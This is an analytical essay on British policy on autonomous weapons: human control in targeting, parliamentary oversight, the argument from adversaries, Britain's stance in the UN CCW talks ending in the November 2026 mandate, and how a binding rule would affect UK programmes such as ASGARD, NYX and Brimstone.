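In June the Chief of the Defence Staff told an audience of software engineers and investors that AI's "time horizon" on cyber tasks, the length of task it can complete alone, was doubling every four or five months (UK government, *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, 2026). He also said he slightly hoped the sceptics of exponential growth were right. Cyber tasks are a poor guide to how well a drone recognises a gun, but if military AI improved at a similar rate, its abilities would double about five times between the two-yearly reviews of JSP 936.

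Andy Burnham's government has so far kept the old wording. In a parliamentary answer about the UN talks, the defence minister Luke Pollard said Britain would seek to use autonomous weapons responsibly, with context-appropriate human involvement and legal, safety and control safeguards. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, which relays a UK Defence Journal story, adds that he wanted people to remain responsible for decisions on the use of force. Pollard also said one advantage of such weapons is that they help forces operate in "contested and access-denied environments". These are often places where the enemy jams radio links and it is hardest to keep a person involved after launch.

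Burnham has also signed two agreements to get better military AI. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a deal of 24 August that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. Britain will be able to train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. On 22 September Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The Ukrainian data should help a classifier recognise Russian guns under real camouflage, but it will probably help less in places where the vehicles, buildings and weather are different.

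### Who would notice a change?

The 2022 rule is in a ministry policy paper, not an act of Parliament, so ministers could rewrite it without a vote. It is therefore important that someone outside the chain of command can learn of a planned change and object.

The ministry's AI ethics advisory panel might have done this, but it has reportedly not met since December 2025, before the February review, Carns's remarks and the investment plan. The panel was a weak check because it only advises, but it had pressed officials on the role of the human in targeting.

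In the investment plan, ministers mention a new AI Expert Advisory Group only as a source of "external expertise", in a sentence about recruiting AI specialists. They do not name its members there, or explain whether it will consider ethics, publish minutes or replace the panel. Technical experts can give the ministry advice it needs on how often a drone will mistake a tractor for a gun, but they have no special authority on how many such mistakes are acceptable, or on whether a machine should search for people at all.

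Parliament will receive an annual update on the plan, starting by July 2027, which the UK government says will report progress and changes in spending plans. MPs should therefore learn if NYX is late, but they may not learn if an Apache crew has stopped approving each shot. Ministers have promised to brief bodies such as the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, on secret programmes. They also published a table of planned spending on "AI and autonomy", which rises from £380m in 2026–27 to £1.3bn in 2029–30. The table is closer to the annual figures the Lords committee wanted than anything ministers offered in 2024, though it still does not separate AI from autonomy.

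None of this covers the most likely kind of change, in which a commander relaxes the rules of engagement for one operation or engineers enable a new mode in a software update. Parliament might find out about either only after something had gone wrong, whereas somebody would probably notice if ministers amended the 2022 paper.

In their 2024 reply to the Lords, ministers defended their policy by arguing that "no other approach would be in line with the values of the British public", Computer Weekly reported. The Lords committee had asked them to find out more about public attitudes. The investment plan has money for a "national conversation" on defence, but the stated purpose of the conversation is to make people more aware of threats and of why the forces need support. It could easily include a question about autonomous weapons, though ministers haven't said it will.

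Polling is of limited help. Semafor's story included a chart comparing views on AI and human control of weapons in Britain, France, Germany, Canada and the United States, but the text does not give the results, the question or the sample. The wording of the question matters because someone who objects to "AI deciding whom to kill" may accept a ship's gun shooting down a missile automatically. A poll that asked only about "AI weapons" would combine these two views, and ministers could not tell from the result whether the public would accept the drone in the wood. A useful survey would describe the target, the place and what a person decides beforehand.

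### The argument from adversaries

Ministers had already raised Carns's reason for wanting to remove the human when they told the Lords in 2024 that Britain's potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible", according to Computer Weekly. They were explaining why Britain needed to make the most of military AI while behaving responsibly itself, whereas Carns was explaining why it might have to remove a safeguard.

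There is reasonable evidence that other countries will use such weapons. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones that find Ukrainian targets by computer vision, although outsiders do not know how much humans are involved. Cole and Wilkinson cite a July 2026 attack by a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. Britain's partners also use such weapons. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can search for and strike 47 types of military equipment, as well as infantry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which is critical of the rush to military AI, accepts that adversaries will field these systems whatever democracies decide.

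But this doesn't show that Britain must remove the human decision. Carns would also have to show that the enemy gains an advantage Britain can match only in that way, and the enemy's ethics have little bearing on that. Whether British pilots lose the link to their drones depends on how good the enemy's jammers are, not on how scrupulous the enemy is. The good arguments for autonomy are about jamming, speed and numbers, and they would be just as good if every other army kept a human in the loop.

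If jamming is the problem, Britain needs autonomy only where links fail and cables or lock-on software won't work. The argument that enemies don't restrain themselves sets no obvious limit, because almost any British rule would look like a handicap. The same reasoning could be used against the ban on attacking civilians, which British forces must obey even if their enemy does not.

International lawyers told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. But Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University warned that doing so could put "significant pressure" on the law governing responsibility, foreseeability and the protection of civilians. For example, if the officer sends her drone to a small area for twenty minutes, she can foresee fairly well what it will meet, and a court can ask whether she took enough care. If her colleague sends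 his across 2,400 square kilometres for six hours, he can foresee much less, so it is harder to show either that he took proper precautions or that he is to blame for a particular death. Dorsey's objection therefore applies most strongly to weapons with loose limits on time and area, and least to a weapon like Brimstone.

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, criticises Carns on different grounds. It calls his two statements contradictory and attributes the contradiction to the insistence on a human in the loop. It argues that an operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is often just signing off on the machine's judgement. Because commanders remain responsible for any weapon they use, the article says, the law should concentrate on what they plan and direct.

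The article is right about hurried approvals, but it goes too far in calling a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions "worse than none at all". A check that works on four flights out of ten still prevents mistakes on those four. It becomes dangerous if planners set loose limits because they expect an operator to catch errors on the other six as well.

On 7 May, three weeks before Carns's interview, two Ukrainian drones heading for a Russian oil facility accidentally hit one in Latvia, where he would later speak. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, that the drones locked on to the Latvian site by themselves, possibly after jamming disrupted them. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the drones correctly recognised an oil facility but were in the wrong country. A limit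 on the type of target would not have prevented the strike, and a limit on place would have worked only if the drones could determine their location or had aborted the attack when they couldn't.

The incident complicates the argument from adversaries, because jamming may be both the reason to make a drone autonomous and the cause of its worst mistakes. Making British drones more autonomous to keep up with an enemy may give that enemy more opportunities to confuse them. The enemy might then turn them against an ally, or against civilians whose deaths would reduce support for Britain.

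Cole and Wilkinson make a broader strategic case for restraint. They accept that AI brings advantages, but warn that rapid investment without safeguards may undermine the security it is meant to provide. Britain relies heavily on American technology, and they report fears in Westminster of a "kill switch" that would let a supplier or its government turn British systems off. Drones that can operate without a radio link could therefore leave Britain more dependent on foreign software. Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. Neither measure would require a person to approve every strike, so ministers could adopt both and still buy weapons that keep working when the link fails.

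## Britain's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Britain would have less reason to fear unscrupulous enemies if a treaty bound them too. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and Britain has taken part throughout while opposing new binding law. In November 2026 Britain and the other parties to a weapons convention agreed to spend two years drawing up an "instrument" on these weapons. They have not decided whether it will be a treaty, so ministers could agree to the work without dropping their opposition to binding law.

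### Geneva and New York

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention works through protocols, which are separate agreements on weapons such as mines and incendiaries, and each state chooses which to join. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Decisions need consensus, so any state can block them.

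The UN General Assembly in New York includes every UN member, more than 60 of which are outside the CCW, and it decides by vote. Its resolutions don't bind states in the way a treaty does, but a majority can use one to open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished text. Britain used this route in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Britain and other supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

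The Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every year since 2023. All members vote on each resolution first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Britain was one of 164 states that supported the first resolution there, with five against, and the full Assembly adopted it by 152 votes to 4. Lord Coaker told Parliament, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that Britain "joined 161 other states" in voting for the second in November 2024. The full Assembly adopted that resolution by 166 votes to 3. Support in the committee fell to 156 in 2025, when the United States voted against. According to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), it rose to 163 in October 2026 for a resolution that called on states to negotiate an instrument.

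Despite its votes in the Assembly, Britain still preferred the CCW as the forum for talks. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, where Britain helped to lead a joint statement that called the CCW the world's "best opportunity to make progress". *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, claims that the statement's real purpose was to stop states from discussing the subject anywhere but Geneva. The group does not prove this motive, but the statement fits Britain's consistent preference for the forum in which it has a veto.

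### What Britain has asked for

Britain has opposed a ban on autonomous weapons since soon after the UN talks began. In 2015 the Foreign Office was already arguing that existing law was sufficient. In 2019 the expert group agreed on guiding principles. According to Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, the group affirmed that the law of armed conflict still applies and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons. The group also recognised that people can interact with a weapon at various stages of its life, an idea that Britain had put forward in a 2018 paper and later used to defend its own policy.

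Britain could accept these principles easily because they created no new duties. After the CCW's December 2021 review conference, the Ministry of Defence told an MP, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, that it did not support calls for "a specific legally binding instrument".

In 2023 states put competing proposals to the group. Britain joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in sponsoring "Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems", which set out how existing law limits such weapons. Fourteen other states, most of them Latin American, wanted a new treaty and proposed a draft "Protocol VI", which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists. The sponsors of the draft articles laid them out like a treaty but wanted only to restate obligations they thought states already had.

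The parties adopted neither proposal. That November they told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and Britain joined the consensus, as Lord Coaker recalled in UK Defence Journal's *UK commited to global discussion on autonomous weapons*. States could support this wording whether or not they wanted a treaty. The Dutch government, whose ambassador chaired the group, called the mandate a "carefully crafted formula" in its *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

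The fullest account of the British argument is the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, which the government sent in 2024 after the first General Assembly resolution asked states for their views. Officials cited Article 36 weapons reviews and the rule in Additional Protocol I that states must provide commanders with legal advisers. They argued that a state cannot shift responsibility to a machine and that a commander remains accountable for a weapon that selects its own targets. They concluded that there is "no gap" for a treaty to fill.

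British officials thought states needed more help applying the law, so Britain proposed a document that would state authoritatively how the law applies to autonomous weapons and collect good practice on testing, training and the division of work between people and machines. Officials argued that autonomy might even protect civilians by giving people better evidence for their decisions. They called the consensus rule "crucial" because any new rules would have to apply to all the countries likely to build these weapons.

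Such a document could be quite useful, because an officer choosing a search area for a drone would learn more from worked examples than from a treaty article telling her to exercise control. States could also revise the document as the technology changed, whereas they rarely amend treaties.

But officials made the "no gap" argument harder to defend by writing in the same submission that human involvement "must result in meaningful human control", a phrase no treaty contains. If existing law already requires such control, Britain would give up little by writing the requirement into a treaty. Otherwise there is a gap, and Britain is filling it with national policy that other states need not follow.

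The government could reply that the drawback of a treaty lies in its drafting. The text would be a compromise, courts may read it more strictly than its negotiators intended, and a state that takes law seriously will lose more freedom than one that cheats. This is a reasonable worry about a badly written treaty, but it doesn't show that existing law has no gap.

The insistence on including every major power is also hard to reconcile with Britain's record. In a working paper for the CCW, the United Kingdom (2025) promised to keep urging states to join the conventions that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Supporters negotiated both conventions outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Britain evidently thinks a treaty can be worth having without them.

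The same paper contains better evidence for the British view. Officials noted that the CCW's own, weaker protocol on mines had become more relevant because more states would soon be bound by "its provisions only". Finland, Poland and the Baltic states were then leaving the mine ban because they feared Russia. A strict treaty that frightened states abandon may protect civilians little more than a modest one that every state keeps. Nobody can be sure whether states would also abandon a strict treaty on autonomous weapons, but Britain is buying its drones for the kind of war Finland feared when it left the mine ban.

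### The case for new law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most developed proposal. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and it would restrict all others.

The restrictions would apply to everything else. In its working paper for the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended that states use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature". A self-propelled gun is a military objective by nature because it has no civilian purpose. A farmhouse is not, although it would become a lawful target if the enemy used it as a headquarters. Under this rule, a commander could still order a strike on that headquarters, but could not leave a drone to determine which farmhouses the enemy was using and attack them.

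This limit is sensible because software can identify the shape of a gun in camera images far more reliably than it can identify what people in a building are doing. The ban on targeting people is sensible for a similar reason, since a machine would have to recognise when a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also object on moral grounds to letting machines select human beings as targets, even if the machines become good at it.

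The ban would hamper an army short of soldiers. Infantry and drone crews do much of the fighting in Ukraine. If Britain accepted the ban and its enemy did not, British drones would have to wait for an operator or attack only equipment. The ban would also give the gunner in the wood limited protection, because a drone could still attack his gun while he was sitting in it.

Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued before the group's last session that states had talked for long enough and had a text they could negotiate from. Brazil had already read out a statement for 42 countries on 5 September 2025, which said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW" on the basis of the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Article 36's published list of supporters includes 16 NATO members,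 among them France, Germany, Italy and Norway.

Britain did not join the statement, though it agreed with its neighbours about the quality of the draft. Two months later, in the working paper that praised the mine ban, its diplomats called the draft "the best opportunity for this group to fulfill its mandate". They wanted to use it for "further discussions and deliberations", whereas the 42 states wanted to start negotiating an agreement from it.

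Ministers gave similar answers at home. In November 2025, when asked about treaty negotiations in 2027, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty said that the CCW was the right forum and that Britain supported its existing mandate, according to Parallel Parliament. In December, Baroness Chapman called existing law "robust and adaptable" and wanted the talks to focus on norms. In Parallel Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2025), she introduced this as Britain's "current view", which leaves ministers some room to change it.

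By September 2026, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the draft. Of these, 70 were among the CCW's 128 parties, enough to begin negotiations if the CCW decided by majority vote instead of consensus.

### British wording and the group's draft

The group developed its draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) over two years as a "rolling text", which the chair revised after each round of comments. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), goes further than British policy in several places.

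| Subject | Group's draft, December 2025 | British position |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Any that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator carrying out those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters | No official definition. A weapon is not "fully autonomous" if there is context-appropriate human involvement, and setting parameters can count as involvement |
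| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Context-appropriate human involvement", which according to the 2024 submission must result in meaningful human control |
| Limits on use | States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks | The 2022 paper mentions "operational parameters" without listing them. JSP 936, the ministry's directive on AI, adds that bounds may concern place, time or task |
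| Changes during a mission | States should ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person | A new legal review after "material changes" to the weapon. The 2022 paper has no rule for changes during a mission |
| Stopping the weapon | States should ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself | Users must withdraw a misbehaving system from service. The 2022 paper has no rule for a weapon already in flight |
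| Permitted targets | States should restrict use to a defined perimeter and to "military objects" | Whatever the law of war allows |

A witness once told a parliamentary committee that Britain's phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" might catch on. The UN draft uses "context-appropriate" but replaces "involvement" with "judgement and control", which makes it harder to count engineers' work years before an attack as meeting the standard. The draft also calls for a human to assess the legal obligations raised by the identification, selection and engagement of targets. British officials can point out that the draft, like their own policy, calls for human control across the whole life of a weapon, but they can't use that to avoid the clause on legal assessment.

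Most of the draft's practical limits are worded with "should", and none is numerical. The officer's colleague could not use the draft to determine whether his search is too long or too wide, but he would at least have to consider the number of attacks as well as the place and time. A separate clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The colleague would struggle to show that he had anticipated the effects of a search in which nearly a third of the attacks could hit civilian vehicles.

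The definition is the most awkward part for Britain. In 2024 ministers refused to adopt the Lords committee's wording, partly because it described what a weapon could do and ignored the controls people put on it. The group has now settled on the same approach. When it finished its report in September 2026, the chair recorded an agreed understanding that the characterisation, as diplomats call the definition, depends on capability. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to an automatic UN transcript. He added that the group had considered and rejected versions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

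The group adopted the report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's later remarks to a preparatory committee. Britain therefore did not block the kind of definition that it had refused to adopt itself. It did not promise to use the definition, which is a working characterisation that leaves future understandings open. But ministers had also argued that an official British definition would become the starting point for a treaty. The talks now have a starting point whether or not Britain adopts its own definition, so that reason for refusing is now much weaker.

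The chair also explained an exception that seems to cover weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". He said this meant a group that the attack's planners had identified themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category of objects from which the weapon chooses. When the officer sends a drone after the four guns her analysts found in the wood, she could argue that she has chosen a specific group and that the drone therefore falls outside the definition. Her colleague could not argue this, because he sends his drone to look for any military vehicle.

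The distinction gives people a reason to find the enemy before they launch, which makes the search safer. But it depends on what the drone actually does. The officer chose a particular artillery battery, but the drone responds to anything that matches the pattern, so if that battery leaves and another unit's guns arrive, it will attack those. States will probably argue over this exception for years, because it could exempt many weapons that search for targets within a small area from the rules entirely.

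The final report is weaker than the draft that went into the last session. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) records that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. States removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. They also dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final report still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

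If states adopted the September text unchanged as a treaty, JSP 936 would require much more of project teams than the treaty would, but the treaty would set stricter limits during an attack than the 2022 paper does.

Governments interpret even the agreed words differently. Just before the report's adoption, Turkey said that it did not read "control" as requiring constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use, and that "must" reflected only obligations a state already had. Britain took the same view of constant supervision in its 2022 paper, so British officials would probably be comfortable with Turkey's reading of "control".

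### What states agreed in November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran out with the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of the year. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed at least starting formal negotiations.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". In the early hours of 21 November, the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.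 CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that they made no commitment to binding rules.

The expert group will work for two years. It will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and what measures states need to implement it. It must also consider whether the law needs "codification or development", according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, which relays UK Defence Journal. In law, codification means writing down existing rules, and development means making new ones. The group will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW.

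Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Both descriptions of the text are fair. The 2023 mandate asked only for elements of an instrument, so elaborating an instrument is a step forward. But "elaborate" does not commit any state to the result. The parties will need consensus again in 2028, when the states that objected to the word "negotiate" can object to a protocol. Russia or the United States could also agree to a protocol that only codifies existing law, which would disappoint campaigners almost as much as having no protocol.

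### A new position or the old one?

In Parliament, Luke Pollard repeated the old wording on human involvement and said that Britain had joined the consensus. He also described the group's mandate, which includes considering a binding protocol, but in UA.News's account he did not say that Britain wants one. UA.News adds that Britain had "previously" considered existing law sufficient, which suggests that it no longer does, but nothing in its account of Pollard's answer supports that.

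This answer is softer than Britain's flat refusal in 2021. Britain has accepted that the group will work on an instrument and that new law is a possible result. But it had already accepted most of that in 2023, when it agreed to elements "without prejudging" their nature, and ministers continued to tell Parliament for the next two years that existing law was robust.

Joining the consensus is poor evidence that Britain's position has changed. The United States and Russia joined too, and nobody supposes that they now support a treaty. A state can accept such a mandate because it wants a binding protocol, because it expects to settle for good practice, or because it doesn't want to be blamed for the conference's failure. Britain's long-standing proposal for an authoritative statement of existing law would fit under "codification".

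Britain has therefore agreed to a mandate that leaves its position intact. It has shifted more notably on the definition of autonomous weapons, by accepting a capability test as a basis for further work. Its policy would really change if ministers adopted that test at home or declared that they wanted the instrument to be binding.

As long as the United States or Russia is sure to block a strong protocol, the consensus rule also lets British diplomats work constructively on the text without ministers having to decide whether they would sign it. The diplomats do take part seriously, and Automated Decision Research counted Britain among the 26 most active delegations at the March 2026 session. The Lords committee had called on Britain to lead the search for an agreement, but several of its closest allies have now done more to lead it.

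Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks the debate suffers from a "ban or bust" mentality, in which states see a treaty as the only result worth having or the only one worth stopping. His complaint applies to both sides. Campaigners tend to dismiss good practice as a distraction, although officers would need it to apply any treaty. British ministers defend good practice as an alternative to a treaty, although states could write both.

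Britain would face a harder decision if the CCW talks failed in 2028. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate could then go to the General Assembly or hold their own conference, as supporters of the mine ban did, and Britain would have to decide whether to join them without Russia and the United States. Its 2024 submission suggests it would stay away, although its conduct over the Arms Trade Treaty suggests otherwise. By then it would also own more of these weapons, which may influence its decision more than its past positions do.

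### Which programmes would a binding rule affect?

That depends on the rule. Suppose first that states made the December draft binding and changed "should" to "must".

A treaty based on the draft would barely affect Project ASGARD, the British programme in which hurried human decisions are most likely. An officer approves each strike, which counts as human intervention even if she has only 12 seconds to decide, so the combination of software and weapon isn't autonomous under the draft. The draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only in the use of autonomous weapons. That request doesn't cover the program that ranks the officer's targets, which is a decision-support system.

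The Digital Targeting Web is a less certain case. The draft covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology, so a satellite, a ranking program and a rocket launcher could together form one autonomous weapon. The treaty's limits would not apply while people order the strikes. If officials applied "human by exception" to the order to fire, the 950 strikes a day that no officer saw in the earlier example would come under the treaty. Commanders would have to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a human would have to assess the legal obligations. The web's designers could meet some of these requirements by setting limits in advance. A limit on the number of attacks would be the most inconvenient, because the web is meant to allow more attacks.

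The draft treaty's effect on drones would depend on their software. Nyan currently flies to a target that people have chosen, so the draft would not cover it. Nor would it cover Project NYX, as long as Apache crews make the decisions that ministers have promised they will make. The treaty would cover the cheap drones from the Land Lethality Pipeline if they search for targets, and it might cover the uncrewed jets. The Army could still use these drones within tight limits. It would need a way to stop each one in time or make it disable itself, which should be easy because a drone built to dive at targets can also crash itself in a field.

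Older weapons such as Phalanx and Brimstone would probably still be allowed, because they already work within limits of this kind. Brimstone might even fall outside the definition if the crew fired it at a particular column they had already found. The usual warning that a treaty would disarm the Royal Navy therefore doesn't apply to the draft that states have been discussing. It would apply if the draft required a person to approve every target.

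The ICRC's version would be stricter but would affect fewer weapons. It would allow a drone that hunts self-propelled guns if its users could predict what it would do, but ban one that hunts soldiers, however small its search area. It would also ban swarms that select phone masts or farmhouses as targets on their own because the enemy seems to be using them. Ministers have never said that they want either of the banned kinds of weapon, but they haven't ruled them out. If they don't intend to buy any, Britain could accept both rules without any military disadvantage and would gain an argument against states that do. Carns's demand for an option to remove the human "when required" suggests that some in government would rather keep the choice.

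None of these rules could take effect soon. The group has until 2028 to finish, and a CCW protocol comes into force six months after 20 states have agreed to be bound by it. Even then, it binds only the states that have joined it. Britain did not ratify the convention's most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, until November 2024, though states had adopted it in 2003. The investment plan's funding runs out in 2030, so the money could be spent before any new protocol binds Britain.
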